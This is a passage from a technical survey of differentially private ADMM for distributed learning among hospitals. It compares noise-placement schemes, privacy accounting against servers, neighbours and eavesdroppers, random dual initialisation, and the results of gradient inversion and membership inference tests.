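For a linearised step, adding noise to the model is equivalent to dual variable perturbation. The hospital could instead add Gaussian noise with standard deviation 2√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/(nε) to λᵢ before the step and get exactly the same distribution of models, since the denominator doesn't depend on the records. The noise in λᵢ would be constant, and the model would fluctuate less only because it moves less.

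The privacy proof is also simpler, because the gradient is taken at a model that observers already know. This means there is no determinant to bound, and the loss doesn't need a second derivative. The proof doesn't use convexity either, although the accuracy theorem does.

That theorem bounds the excess loss of the models averaged over T rounds. For a smooth loss, the main term per participant is

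4B√(v ln(1.25/δ)) / (nε√T)

where v is the number of features, B is the length of the best weight vector and ε is the budget per round. The error vanishes as T grows, but the total privacy loss grows roughly as ε√T. If the hospitals fix the total instead, T cancels and an error remains.

The bound is too loose to give much information about actual accuracy. One experiment by Huang and colleagues has 104 features, 400 records per participant and B = 89. At ε = 0.1 per round, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 100 rounds, the bound's main term is about 31, whereas a logistic model with all weights at zero has a loss of only 0.69.

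In that experiment, 100 participants trained on the Adult income data. Huang and colleagues report that DP-ADMM had lower loss and fewer errors than Zhang and Zhu's noise in the dual, noise added after exact minimisation, or private gradient descent. DP-ADMM took 5 to 7 seconds for 100 rounds, against 60 to 70 for noise in the dual, because it doesn't have to solve a minimisation problem.

The speed advantage is clearer than the accuracy advantage. At Huang and colleagues' per-round budget of ε = 0.1, Zhang and Zhu's noise has a length of at least 2,080 in the sum of gradients, about twice that of the Gaussian noise. Huang and colleagues chose the regulariser by testing without noise, although Zhang and Zhu had found that noisy training needs a much stronger one. Private gradient descent used every record in every round, so it couldn't benefit from the privacy that random sampling adds. DP-ADMM's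 step sizes also depend on B, which Huang and colleagues got by training on the data without noise, and the stated ε doesn't account for that training.

### Several steps per round

*Differentially Private ADMM for Convex Distributed Learning* (Huang and Gong, 2020) describes a peer-to-peer version in which each participant takes several noisy linearised steps per round and broadcasts the average of the resulting models. Taking ten steps per round instead of one uses the data ten times as often, so each step needs about three times as much noise. Averaging the ten models roughly offsets the extra noise.

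In Huang and Gong's error bound, extra steps reduce the part of the error that comes from unfinished optimisation, while the part due to privacy stays proportional to √v/(nε), with ε now covering the whole run. They call this comparable to the best bounds for pooled data. The dependence on v and ε is the same, but the pooled bound has the total number of records in place of n. So with 100 equally large participants, the distributed bound per participant is 100 times as large as the pooled one.

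In Huang and Gong's experiments on the Adult data, again with 100 participants, accuracy improved as the number of local steps per round rose from 1 to 25 at a total ε of 1. At total ε values of 0.5 and 1, their method had a lower and steadier loss than DP-ADMM, recycled ADMM and both of Zhang and Zhu's methods. Their privacy accounting is also cautious, because it counts every local step as if the participant had published it.

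### Stopping before the exact minimum

The proof for dual variable perturbation requires the exact minimum, which a computer can rarely find. In *Towards Plausible Differentially Private ADMM Based Distributed Machine Learning*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2020) keep the noise in the objective but let the solver stop once the gradient has length at most β. If the objective's curvature is at least K in every direction, the result lies within β/K of the exact minimum. They then add a small amount of Gaussian noise to the model to hide the remaining difference.

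Ding and colleagues scale this second addition of noise to a distance of β/K. But the solver could miss the minimum in opposite directions under two neighbouring datasets, which would make the distance 2β/K. This noise should therefore be twice as large, or its privacy loss should be counted four times. The correction hardly matters at their settings, because they allot only 0.1% of the privacy budget to this noise.

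An improved version broadcasts a new model only if that model lowers the local loss enough. The check includes noise to protect the records, and a participant may broadcast at most 15 times in 30 rounds. As specified, though, the check is too noisy to separate good models from bad ones, and its result is close to random. When Ding and colleagues calculate how much one record can change the loss, they overlook that the loss is an average over 7,000 records. The resulting noise has a scale of at least 12 at every budget they tested, while the clipped improvement in the data loss can't exceed 2.

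They nevertheless found that the improved version did better than the basic one, and that both did better than dual variable perturbation, penalty perturbation and recycled ADMM at the same total budget. If the experiments used the noise as specified, the improved version's advantage over the basic one probably comes from publishing half as often, not from choosing which models to publish. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that Gaussian noise may explain part of the advantage over the older methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of inexact minimisation. Inexact minimisation does make the guarantee apply to software that hospitals can run.

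### Randomising the labels before training

Another option is to add randomness once, before training starts. Randomised response flips each patient's label (readmitted or not) with probability 1/(1 + e^ε), which makes 27% of the labels wrong at ε = 1 and 40% at ε = 0.4. ADMM then runs on the randomised labels. Because post-processing can't weaken differential privacy, the guarantee for the labels holds however many rounds the hospitals run.

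Training can correct for the flips on average by replacing the loss ℓ(y′) on a reported label y′ with

(e^ε ℓ(y′) − ℓ(−y′)) / (e^ε − 1)

For logistic regression, this corrected loss is still convex. Its expected value equals the loss on the true label, but it varies more from record to record, so the hospitals need more records to reach the same accuracy.

In a test of logistic regression with ten servers, accuracy on five benchmark datasets fell by 0.5 to 2.7 percentage points at ε = 1 and by 1.3 to 5.4 points at ε = 0.4. On two other datasets, accuracy was below 60% even without privacy protection, so those results show little about how much the noise reduces accuracy.

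The method loses little accuracy because it protects little. A neighbour may no longer be able to tell whether a patient was readmitted, but can still recover age, diagnoses and other features from the exchanged models. To protect the features, the hospital needs to add noise elsewhere. Adding the same noise vector to the objective in every round would not protect them, because an observer could cancel the noise by subtracting the gradients of two successive rounds.

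### Comparing the results

| Method | Data | ε | δ | Rounds | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the dual (Zhang and Zhu) | Adult | 0.01–1 per round | 0 | about 100 | fewer errors than noise on the model at most ε |
| DP-ADMM (Huang and colleagues) | Adult, 100 × 400 records | 0.01–0.2 per round | 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ | 100 | fewer errors than noise in the dual or on the model |
| Several steps (Huang and Gong) | Adult, 100 participants | 0.5 and 1, whole run | 10⁻⁵ | 10 steps in each | lower loss than DP-ADMM |
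| Inexact minimisation (Ding and colleagues) | Adult, US and Brazilian census data, 5 × 7,000 records | 0.5–10, whole run | 10⁻⁴ | 30 | fewer errors than noise in the dual |
| Randomised labels | five benchmarks, 10 servers | 0.4 and 1, labels only | 0 | any number | 1.3–5.4 and 0.5–2.7 points lost |

The first two rows give ε per round, so they can't be compared with the other rows until they are converted to totals. For DP-ADMM at δ = 10⁻⁵, values of 0.01 to 0.2 per round correspond to totals of about 0.1 to 2.1 over 100 rounds. Zhang and Zhu's noise needs a different conversion, because 0.1 per round gives a total of about 5.3 under Rényi composition, compared with 1.0 for DP-ADMM.

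Experiments with equal totals can still involve very different tasks. Each participant in Ding and colleagues' experiments has 7,000 records, so the same noise is about 17 times smaller relative to the data than it would be with 400. Their larger δ also allows about 10% less noise. Ding and colleagues didn't test DP-ADMM, and Huang and Gong didn't test inexact minimisation, so these experiments don't show which of the newer methods is more accurate.

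The position of the noise matters less than the kind of noise, the number of records per participant and how often the algorithm uses those records. Linearised ADMM with Gaussian noise in the dual is a reasonable choice for a convex model with many features. With few features, the choice of noise is less clear, because in a single round at the same ε and δ = 10⁻⁵, the Gaussian noise vector is shorter only above about 23 features.

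### What a given ε buys against inference

As a hospital accepts a larger ε to gain accuracy, it loses protection against some attacks much sooner than against others. Differential privacy directly limits how well an attacker can tell which of two candidate records is in the data, and membership inference is close to this task. If an attacker wrongly accuses a fraction f of non-members, it can correctly identify at most a fraction e^ε f + δ of members. With f = 1%, this limit is about 2.7% at ε = 1, but it exceeds 100% at ε = 5 and so no longer restricts the attacker.

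For Gaussian noise, the attacker's best result can be calculated exactly. The table below again assumes 105 features and δ = 10⁻⁵, with ε covering the whole run. The attacker knows every other record at the hospital and runs the averaging attack. The middle columns assume the worst case, in which the two candidates' gradients are 2 apart in every round. The last column gives the length of the noise that remains when the attacker tries to recover a record's gradient, whose length is at most 1.

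| Total ε | Correct choices between two candidates | Members found at 1% false alarms | Noise left in the recovered gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 1.7% | 100 |
| 5 | 68% | 8% | 22 |
| 10 | 81% | 29% | 12 |
| 30 | 98% | 98% | 5 |

At a total ε of 30, the attacker can almost always tell which of two very different candidates is in the data, but the recovered gradient is still mostly noise. To reconstruct the gradient, the attacker has to overcome the noise in all 105 directions, and the remaining noise would have a larger norm than the gradient until ε reached about 300.

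This gap is only useful if the attacker really has to recover the whole record. Suppose there are k equally likely candidates for the missing record and δ = 0. The attacker's chance of picking the right one is then at most

e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1)

At ε = 10, the limit on an attacker's chance of picking the right candidate is 99.995% for two candidates and about 2% for a million. Twenty yes-or-no attributes have roughly a million combinations, but an attacker who already knows nineteen of them has only two candidates left. A budget that prevents someone from reconstructing an unknown patient's file may therefore do nothing to stop a former employer from learning that patient's HIV status.

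These bounds cover even attacks that nobody has invented yet, so tests with actual attacks can't replace them. A failed attack shows only that one method didn't work, as with DAGER and its successor TIGER.

The figures in the table apply to single records. If a patient has forty similar records, even a total ε of 1 would let an attacker tell with almost complete certainty whether the hospital holds those records or forty very different ones. The noise left in the patient's combined gradient would be only two and a half times as long as the gradient itself.

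## What a server, a neighbour or an outsider can learn

The ε values so far apply to an observer who sees every message. A company that licenses the finished classifier sees much less, and so does a hospital that receives messages only from its neighbours. The same run protects a participant better against these observers, because the other participants' noise also masks that participant's contribution.

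Three versions of differential privacy differ only in what counts as the output. In local differential privacy, the output is every message a participant sends, so the guarantee covers a server and an eavesdropper. In central differential privacy, it is only the global model. In network differential privacy, it is what one other participant receives, so ε can differ for every pair of participants.

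### ADMM as a repeated map

Cyffers and colleagues derive all three guarantees from one description of ADMM. In the server form, the global model g is the average of the participants' auxiliary variables uᵢ. Each round maps the current auxiliary variables to new ones, and training ends when another round would leave them unchanged. For convex losses this map is non-expansive, meaning a full round never moves two starting points further apart.

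In the average-stay example with γ = 1 and s = ½, a round moves uᵢ halfway towards the hospital's own average. Hospital 1's average is 2 days, so a run that starts with u₁ at 0 moves it to 1, and a run that starts with u₁ at 10 moves it to 6. The distance between the two runs falls from 10 to 5.

The private version adds a Gaussian noise vector r, whose entries have standard deviation σ:

new uᵢ = uᵢ + 2s(wᵢ − g) + s r

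This has the same effect on the message to the server as noise on the local model. But the noise also stays in uᵢ, and the next local minimisation penalises wᵢ for its distance from 2g − uᵢ. Expanding that penalty gives a term (1/γ)uᵢ·w, so from the next round on, the noise adds a linear term to the local objective, as noise in a dual variable does.

To find how much noise is needed, set the slope of the local problem to zero:

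wᵢ = 2g − uᵢ − γ∇Lᵢ(wᵢ)

If the slope of the loss never exceeds 1, wᵢ lies within γ of 2g − uᵢ whatever data the participant holds. Replacing the participant's entire dataset therefore moves wᵢ by at most 2γ and uᵢ by at most 4sγ. The noise in uᵢ has standard deviation sσ, so the step size s cancels, and each contribution adds 8αγ²/σ² to the Rényi total of order α. This protection is participant-level and doesn't depend on how many records the participant has.

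Publishing the last local models would void the guarantee, because the server could solve the same equation for the exact gradient. The noise from earlier rounds would not prevent this, since it is contained in g and uᵢ, which the server knows. The global model is safe to release because it depends on the data only through the noisy auxiliary variables.

### One thousand participants

Suppose 1,000 participants each contribute 50 times, with σ = 20γ and δ = 10⁻⁵. The server sees every change in every uᵢ, so its Rényi total is 50 × 8α/400 = α. The best order α gives ε = 7.8, so the odds can shift by a factor of about 2,400.

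An outsider sees only averages. If all 1,000 participants contribute in every round, averaging divides one participant's influence by 1,000. It also reduces the noise, but only by a factor of √1,000, or about 32, because the independent noise vectors partly cancel. The participant's influence relative to the noise is therefore about 32 times smaller, and the Rényi total, which depends on the square of this ratio, is 1,000 times smaller. This lowers ε to about 0.22, even for an outsider who sees the global model after every round.

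Cyffers and colleagues overstate this amplification by aggregation. They divide the Rényi total by m² when m participants contribute to a round. This accounts for each participant's smaller influence on the average but not for the average's smaller noise, so the correct divisor is m. *Differential Privacy of Decentralized Learning* (Koskela and Kulkarni, 2025) uses the correct scaling as its baseline for a central server, where averaging n noisy messages reduces the sensitivity, relative to one participant's noise, by a factor of √n. In the example, dividing by m² would give ε = 0.007 instead of 0.22. Cyffers and colleagues' accuracy result for the federated algorithm also relies on the m² bound, so it assumes too little noise.

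Amplification by subsampling, which Liu and colleagues also use, is the privacy gained by hiding who took part in each round. If the server secretly picks 100 of the 1,000 participants in each round, and the noise is large enough, the Rényi loss per round falls by a factor of roughly 100. However, 50 contributions per participant then take 500 rounds instead of 50, and each average contains only 100 noise vectors instead of 1,000. Together these changes bring the total loss back to about what it is with full participation. Sampling reduces the work in each round and lets participants be offline, but it gives no extra privacy for a fixed number of contributions. There is no amplification against the server, because it knows whom it picked.

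### A model that wanders from participant to participant

The fully decentralised version has no server. The participant holding g updates its own uᵢ, adds 1/n of the change to g, and sends the new g to a randomly chosen participant. By the time g reaches a particular observer, other participants have usually added their own noise to it.

Amplification by iteration measures this extra protection. In the simplest case, the later steps only add noise, so after m steps the noise variance is m times as large and the Rényi loss is 1/m of the original. The general theorem extends this to any sequence of non-expansive steps. Its proof splits the difference between the two datasets into m equal parts, and the noise at each step masks one part. Because the loss is proportional to the square of the difference, each part contributes 1/m² of the original loss, and the m parts together contribute 1/m.

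On a complete network, where everyone can send to everyone, the observer is the next recipient with probability 1/n, the one after that with nearly the same probability, and so on. Averaging 1/m over these possibilities gives about (ln n)/n. The resulting bound for a participant who contributes K times is

8αKγ² ln n / (σ²n)

For 1,000 participants, this is 145 times smaller than the local bound. The theorem and the local guarantee both count only a participant's own contributions, so the gain is (ln n)/n. Below the theorem, Cyffers and colleagues instead give the gain as (ln n)/n², which would be a factor of about 145,000. The n² appears if the theorem's bound is written in terms of all the steps in the walk, since each participant makes only about one in n of them.

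The theorem also requires σ > 2γ√(α(α − 1)). With σ = 20γ, this limits the order α to about 10.5. The smallest ε would come from an order of about 42, so the limit raises ε from 0.57 to 1.3.

| Observer | What the observer sees | Rényi total | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server or eavesdropper | every participant's changes | α | 7.8 |
| Outsider | the global model | 0.001α | 0.22 |
| Another participant in the random walk | the model whenever it arrives | 0.0069α | 1.3 |

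The figure for the random walk assumes that recipients don't know the model's path. An ordinary network connection reveals the sender, so a recipient would know whose contribution came last and that no one else has added noise since.

### What the proofs leave out

A more basic problem is that the proof for the random walk treats each participant's step as non-expansive, but that property holds for a round in which everyone updates. Suppose the loss of participant i is flat around the current model, so that wᵢ = 2g − uᵢ. Its step then adds 2s(g − uᵢ)/n to the model. If two runs have the same uᵢ but values of g that differ by 1, the step increases the difference to 1 + 2s/n. With 1,000 participants and s = ½, the difference grows by 0.1% per step. Growth this slow may not change the bound's order of magnitude, but the published proof doesn't establish the bound.

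The underlying difficulty is that participants keep their auxiliary variables between visits, so the next step depends on more than the travelling model. This also affects the guarantee against the outsider. Its proof adds up the rounds as if each depended only on the released models and the data, but each also depends on auxiliary variables that the outsider never sees. The guarantee against the server doesn't have this gap, because the server can compute every uᵢ from the changes it receives. The ε of 7.8 is therefore supported by a complete argument, while 0.22 and 1.3 are estimates.

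*Privacy Amplification by Iteration for ADMM with (Strongly) Convex Objective Functions* (Chan, Xie and Zhao, 2023) deals with a similar difficulty in a variant that uses one gradient per step. Each user passes on both the model and the dual variable, but only the model receives noise. An iteration can move two runs farther apart under the usual measure of distance, so Chan, Xie and Zhao construct a different measure under which it can't.

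Chan and colleagues also have to protect a dual that receives no noise of its own. After one iteration the dual is completely exposed, and no finite bound on the privacy loss holds, however noisy the model is. They treat two iterations as one step so that two separate noise vectors can protect the model and the dual. They prove that the first user's privacy loss to someone who sees only the final variables falls in proportion to 1/T after T iterations, or exponentially if the losses are strongly convex. Putting the users in random order extends the protection to everyone. In this variant, noise on the model is enough to protect the dual, provided that later users add their noise honestly and don't collude with the observer.

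Experiments add little evidence for the ADMM of Cyffers and colleagues. They tested it only on a Lasso problem, a linear regression with a penalty that sets many weights to zero, using synthetic data with 1,000 records and 64 features. Each user held one record, and the server sampled 10% of users per round. They didn't test the random walk. Private ADMM reached a lower objective than private gradient descent when ε was small, and both levelled off at larger ε. They tuned both methods at the smallest ε, and ADMM had one more parameter to tune. The squared loss has no limit on its slope, so they clipped wᵢ − g to a maximum length instead of relying on the bound above.

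### Hiding individual messages from the server

Secure aggregation uses cryptography to let the server learn only the sum of the participants' messages, which is all it needs to update g in this form of ADMM.

*Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (Wei, Nait-Abdesselam and Jammine, 2026) uses secret sharing to hide each client's contribution in gradient-based federated learning. Each client adds Laplace noise to its gradient and splits the result into random shares, one for each of several intermediate servers. A value of 0.7 might become 41.2, −17.9 and −22.6. Each intermediate server adds up the shares from all clients and passes on only the total, and the main server adds these totals. Recovering one client's value requires all of its shares, so a single compromised server learns nothing about it. Real systems use modular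 arithmetic, which makes each share look uniformly random.

With secure aggregation, the server in the example learns no more than the outsider, so the ε against it falls from 7.8 to 0.22. The participants could instead add less noise. For ε = 1 against the server, they need σ = 139γ without secure aggregation but only σ = 4.4γ with it. The noise in the global model also becomes 32 times smaller, the same level as with a trusted curator.

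However, the guarantee now depends on the cryptography. If the server obtained the individual messages, noise of σ = 4.4γ would leave each participant with an ε of about 52. Dekker and colleagues showed that repeated exact sums can reveal individual values, so the noise is still necessary.

### Collusion and wiretaps

Colluding participants can subtract their own contributions and noise from a sum. If 100 of the 1,000 participants collude with the server under secure aggregation, the noise of the other 900 remains, and ε rises only from 0.22 to 0.23. Even with 900 colluders, ε is 0.69.

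The random walk is much more sensitive to collusion. On average, a group of q participants receives the model n/q steps after a contribution, so less noise has accumulated. Extending the calculation of Cyffers and colleagues to this case replaces (ln n)/n with (q/n) ln(n/q). This gives an ε of 1.7 for 10 colluders and 3.5 for 100, compared with 1.3 for a single observer. If everyone else colludes, the group sees the model immediately after each contribution, and ε is again 7.8.

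A single eavesdropper on all the links has the same effect. By comparing the model before and after a participant's step, the eavesdropper can recover that participant's noisy change, which is what the server sees in the other protocol. Encrypting the links hides the models but not who is communicating with whom, so the eavesdropper can still follow the model's path. If the eavesdropper shares that path with a participant, the network guarantee is undermined, because the participant then knows how many noisy steps separate it from each contribution.

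A hospital that can't rule out large coalitions should therefore either use the local bound to decide how much noise to add or use secure aggregation. All these figures also assume that every honest participant adds its noise.

### Tighter accounting for partial views

Since 2025, several groups have calculated more exactly what a participant can learn from its limited view, mostly by no longer counting the same information twice. Suppose a neighbour receives x + r, where x depends on the data and r is noise, and later receives a model that contains half of x + r. The second message reveals nothing more about x, but an analysis that treats the messages separately counts a privacy loss for each.

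Bellet, Cyffers and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Privacy Guarantees for Decentralized Learning via Matrix Factorization*, write everything an observer learns as

AG + BZ

where G contains all the gradients, Z contains all the noise, and the matrices A and B describe the protocol and the observer's view. The matrices show which combinations of gradients the observer really sees and how much noise covers them. For decentralised gradient descent on four networks, this lowered the calculated Rényi loss by up to a factor of ten between participants one or two links apart. At three links or more, the reduction was at least a factor of 100. The earlier method had found no benefit over the local guarantee within two links.

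The same calculation can be used to design better noise. In MAFALDA-SGD, each participant correlates its own noise over time, so that later noise partly cancels earlier noise in the model. Bellet and colleagues tested it by predicting house prices with a small neural network on a graph of 148 Facebook users. At the same local ε, the test loss was 31% lower on average than with existing methods, and reaching a given test loss required half the ε. This improvement holds even against an observer who sees every message.

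Li, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Privacy–Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Federated Learning via f-Differential Privacy*, study gradient descent by random walk. f-differential privacy replaces ε and δ with a curve that gives, for each rate of false alarms, the smallest possible rate of missed detections. They also calculate when the model first reaches the observer, where earlier work used a looser estimate. Tighter accounting means less noise for the same ε, so the test accuracy on handwritten digits improved:

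| Network | ε | Earlier Rényi accounting | Rényi with exact arrival times | f-differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 5 | 81.3% | 85.2% | 86.9% |
| Complete | 10 | 86.7% | 88.4% | 89.1% |
| Expander (sparse but well connected) | 5 | 64.7% | 70.6% | 79.2% |
| Expander | 10 | 79.7% | 82.3% | 85.4% |

Most of the improvement on the complete network comes from the arrival times, but the change to f-differential privacy contributes more on the sparse network. Li and colleagues set the noise for what one particular user could learn about another, so other pairs on the sparse network may have a different ε.

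They also analyse noise that neighbours generate together. Two neighbours agree on a secret random vector, which one adds and the other subtracts. These vectors hide individual messages but cancel in the average, so each participant also adds a little independent noise to protect the average itself. If the shared noise is large and q of n participants collude, the protection approaches that of an average over the n − q others. This gives nearly the benefit of secure aggregation without needing a server. In ADMM, however, the shared noise would also stay in each uᵢ and change the next local problem, so it wouldn't necessarily cancel completely.

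Koskela and Kulkarni find that ordinary gossip averaging can protect a participant from one observer as well as a trusted central server would, depending on the network. In well-connected random networks of 50 participants, every pair they sampled met their condition for this. On a large ring, pairs separated by less than about a sixth of the way round do not meet it. In realistic tests, their upper and lower bounds on the privacy loss agree to within a few percent, so better accounting could gain little there. In a logistic regression test at ε = 2, accuracy was almost the same as with central training, even on a sparse network.

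### Whether the new accounting covers ADMM

All these experiments use gradient methods. The private ADMM of Cyffers and colleagues nevertheless fits the form AG + BZ if the server applies no regulariser of its own. Substituting the expression for wᵢ into the update gives

new uᵢ = (1 − 2s)uᵢ + 2sg − 2sγ∇Lᵢ(wᵢ) + s r

which is linear in the gradient and the noise. The participant also computes the gradient before it draws the noise for that round, as the theorem of Bellet and colleagues requires. Linearised ADMM with Gaussian noise meets both conditions too. Zhang and Zhu's dual variable perturbation doesn't, because exact minimisation with a noisy dual makes the gradient depend on the same round's noise. The new accounting therefore can't tighten the guarantee of the original method.

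Existing proofs may also fail to cover ADMM when the observer has only a partial view. Bellet and colleagues state their theorem for gradients that may depend on anything in the past. Koskela and Kulkarni, who build on it, limit their formal guarantee to gradients that depend only on the data and on what the observer has already seen. This excludes ordinary gossip training, including their own experiment, because participants compute gradients at models the observer hasn't seen. The narrower claim is safer for ADMM, where the hidden auxiliary variables cause the same problem. Until a proof accounts for these variables, hospitals can use the new methods to calculate ADMM's local guarantee, but not to justify adding less noise to protect against a neighbour.

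## Random starting values for the duals that leave the model unchanged

The defences so far reduce accuracy because participants add noise that reaches the trained model. *Privacy-Preserving Distributed Optimization via Subspace Perturbation* (Li, Heusdens and Christensen, 2020) proposed randomising only the starting values. Before the first round, each participant draws large random values for the auxiliary variables on its links and sends them to its neighbours over encrypted connections. ADMM or PDMM then runs as usual, with no further noise or encryption. For a convex problem with a single best answer, the model converges to the same answer as with zero starting values. An observer who doesn't know the starting values can no longer compute a participant's gradient.

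### A pattern that cancels at every participant

Suppose three hospitals have average stays of 2, 6 and 4 days, and each is linked to the other two. In the link-based form, a hospital's local problem depends on its neighbours only through the signed sum of the values they send. On each link, the lower-numbered hospital uses a plus sign and the other a minus sign.

If we add a number a to the duals in both directions on links 1–2 and 2–3, and subtract it in both directions on link 1–3, the extra amounts cancel at each hospital: a − a at hospital 1, −a + a at hospital 2, and a − a at hospital 3. The sums don't change, so the models don't either. ADMM's update averages the two directions of a link before adding the model's contribution. Both directions have the same extra amount, so it remains in the duals for the rest of the run.

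To see how this hides anything, suppose hospital 2 is curious about hospital 1. With c = 1, hospital 1's gradient is

−z(2→1) − z(3→1) − 2w₁

Hospital 2 knows everything here except z(3→1). If all starting values are zero, it can work out the missing part at the end of training, when all models have reached 4. Without the common model's part, the links 1–2, 2–3 and 1–3 carry −4/3, 2/3 and −2/3. The third value always equals the sum of the other two when a = 0, so hospital 2 can get it by adding the values on its own links. It then computes hospital 1's gradient as 4/3 + 2/3 = 2 and subtracts it from 4 to get hospital 1's average stay of 2 days.

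With a = 100, the same calculation gives a gradient of −298. Hospital 2 can't correct for a, because a is one sixth of the signed sum of all six starting values, and two of those values were sent over the encrypted link between hospitals 1 and 3.

### The two subspaces and their dimensions

A network with m links has 2m auxiliary numbers for each model parameter. Training changes these numbers only in certain patterns. Participant i adds a multiple of its model, with the appropriate signs, to everything it sends, and the next update carries this change over to the opposite directions. All combinations of these patterns form the convergent subspace, where the variables settle during training.

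The non-convergent subspace contains everything perpendicular to those patterns. A set of values belongs to it if the signed sum of arriving values is zero at every participant and so is the signed sum of departing values. Since the local minimisation uses only the arriving sum, this component has no effect on any model. The models don't affect it either, so its update is simply

new z(i→j) = (1 − θ) × old z(i→j) + θ × z(j→i)

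ADMM (θ = ½) replaces the values for the two directions of a link with their average after one round, and this average then stays the same, while PDMM (θ = 1) swaps the two values in every round.

For ADMM, the lasting component therefore has one number per link, or m in total. Each of the n participants imposes one condition: its signed sum must be zero. One condition is redundant in a connected network, because every link's number enters with a plus at one end and a minus at the other, so the conditions add up to 0 = 0. This leaves

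m − (n − 1) = m − n + 1

masking dimensions per model parameter, which is the number of independent loops in the network. A triangle has 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, the pattern above. Five hospitals in a ring also have one, and five hospitals that are all linked to each other have six. A star, with a server in the middle and no other links, has one link fewer than it has participants, and therefore no masking dimension. PDMM gives the same counts for the triangle and the star.

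With a central server, no random component lasts through training. The server is also at one end of every link, so it knows all the starting values and can compute every client's gradient from the first round. Yu and colleagues conclude from the missing dimension that ADMM and PDMM have no privacy benefit in a star network.

That is right when the server is the observer, but a network without a loop can still protect against an outside eavesdropper. Take two hospitals with average stays of 2 and 6 days and a single link between them. Hospital 1 starts with a secret value q and hospital 2 with p, and afterwards they send only changes. The eavesdropper can compute 2 − q and 6 + p from the changes, and can learn from the finished model that the averages sum to 8, but it can't separate either average from its secret value. Encrypting the starting values on a link between two honest hospitals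 is enough to protect against this eavesdropper.

### What still leaks

Yu and colleagues write each auxiliary variable as its starting value plus all later changes. The changes are public, so the condition for a local minimum becomes

∇Lᵢ(wᵢ(t)) + Σⱼ ±z₀(j→i) = a quantity the observers can compute

where z₀ denotes a starting value and the sum runs over the honest neighbours of participant i. The observers here are a group of honest-but-curious participants who also listen to all traffic. They know the starting values on their own links, which is why only honest neighbours contribute to the mask.

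The mask is the same in every round t. It acts like a secret linear term that the hospital adds to its loss once. The observers therefore can't reduce it by averaging over many rounds, as they can with fresh noise in the dual, but they can remove it completely by subtracting one round from another. However large the variance of the starting values, the observers learn the change in each honest participant's gradient between any two rounds.

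They also learn every participant's model in every round. All models end up equal to their own final model, and they can use the transmitted changes to work backwards from it. Finally, they learn the sum of the gradients over each connected group of honest participants. They can remove the masks from this sum because the first messages reveal the difference between the two starting values on every link.

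How much this reveals depends on the loss. For average stays, the gradient is the model minus the hospital's average, so it changes by the same amount as the model and the change reveals nothing new. The sum of gradients reveals the total of the honest hospitals' averages, but if those hospitals are all connected, observers can work out that total from the final answer anyway. Li, Heusdens and Christensen call this perfect security, meaning that the messages reveal nothing beyond what follows from the exact result and the observers' own data.

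They also claim perfect security for least-squares regression, but the later analysis contradicts this. The gradient of a hospital's squared loss is Aw − b, where A contains, for each pair of features, the sum of their products over all patients. The change in the gradient is therefore A times the change in the model. Once the models have changed in as many independent directions as there are features, the observers can solve for all of A. If the features are diagnoses, A shows how many patients have both diagnoses in each pair. The mask hides only b, which involves the outcomes.

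Protection also depends on how the honest participants are connected. If curious participants cut an honest hospital off from all other honest ones, its connected group has only one member, and the group's sum of gradients is that hospital's own gradient. In a ring of five, hospital 2 loses its protection if hospitals 1 and 3 collude, even if hospitals 4 and 5 are honest. If the network has only one honest participant, that participant has no protection, however the links are arranged. Li, Heusdens and Christensen require each honest participant to have at least one honest neighbour.

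### Measuring the leak in bits

Both papers measure leakage by mutual information,

I(X; O) = H(X) − H(X | O)

where X is the private data, O is everything the observers see, and H is uncertainty, usually in bits. A yes-or-no attribute with even odds has one bit of uncertainty. Observers who become 73% sure of the answer have gained 0.16 bits.

A mask of finite size already keeps this number small. If a Gaussian mask has ten times the variance of the value it hides, one masked reading reveals at most 0.07 bits, and with a hundred times the variance, at most 0.007. In simulated least-squares problems on a random network of 20 participants, Li, Heusdens and Christensen raised the variance of the starting values from 10² to 10⁶. The error started higher but converged at the same speed. In the two-hospital example, where the error halves in each round, starting values a thousand times as large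 add about ten rounds.

The main theorem of Yu and colleagues places the leak between two bounds:

I(X; gradients sent to a server) ≥ I(X; decentralised messages) ≥ I(X; models, gradient changes and group sums)

In both outer terms, O also includes the curious participants' own data. The first inequality becomes an equality when the starting values are zero, and the second approaches equality as their variance grows without limit.

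The proof of the first inequality treats the models in the two protocols as the same, but a server gives everyone one global model, while decentralised participants have different local models during training. The argument therefore supports only the claim that masked gradients reveal no more than the same gradients would without masks. It doesn't establish whether ADMM reveals less than ordinary federated averaging. The comparison also assumes that the server receives every gradient individually, without secure aggregation.

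The privacy gain can be zero in logistic regression. When each participant holds one record, the change in the gradient between two rounds is enough to recover that record's features, as in the simulation by Yu and colleagues with 60 participants.

Their conclusion that there is no privacy gap concerns the features. The subtraction that removes the mask also removes the label, because changing the label shifts the gradient by the same amount in every round, as the mask does. Random starting values therefore hide whether a patient was readmitted, apart from what the group sum reveals. In a small group, observers who know the features can check every combination of labels against that sum. Random starting values give roughly the same protection as randomised labels. They don't reduce accuracy, but they offer no guarantee in terms of ε.

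### Tests on deep networks

No such formula exists for deep networks, so Yu and colleagues ran attacks. They first checked that decentralised training works when PDMM is used with approximate local solutions. Ten participants trained LeNet, a small image classifier, on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on the photographs of CIFAR-10, and eight participants trained the larger VGG-11. Accuracy was close to that of training with a server.

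| Attack | Data and model | Participants | Result compared with gradients sent to a server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient inversion from gradient changes, 1 to 8 images per participant | MNIST and CIFAR-10, two-layer network | 50 | worse reconstructions at every batch size |
| Gradient inversion from the group sum, honest groups of 2, 4 and 8 | the same | 50 | worse reconstructions, and worse still in larger groups |
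| Membership inference from the group sum | 4,000 purchase records, four-layer network | 10 | less membership information |

They scored reconstructions by structural similarity, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for an unrelated image, but they plotted the scores without giving the numbers. Gradient changes are harder to invert partly because the labels cancel out, so the attacker has to try every possible label. Combining gradient changes with group sums didn't improve the attack. The results were similar with two other inversion attacks, with the networks VGG-11 and AlexNet, and with more varied photographs. The advantage over a server shrank as the share of curious participants grew, and it disappeared when only one honest participant remained.

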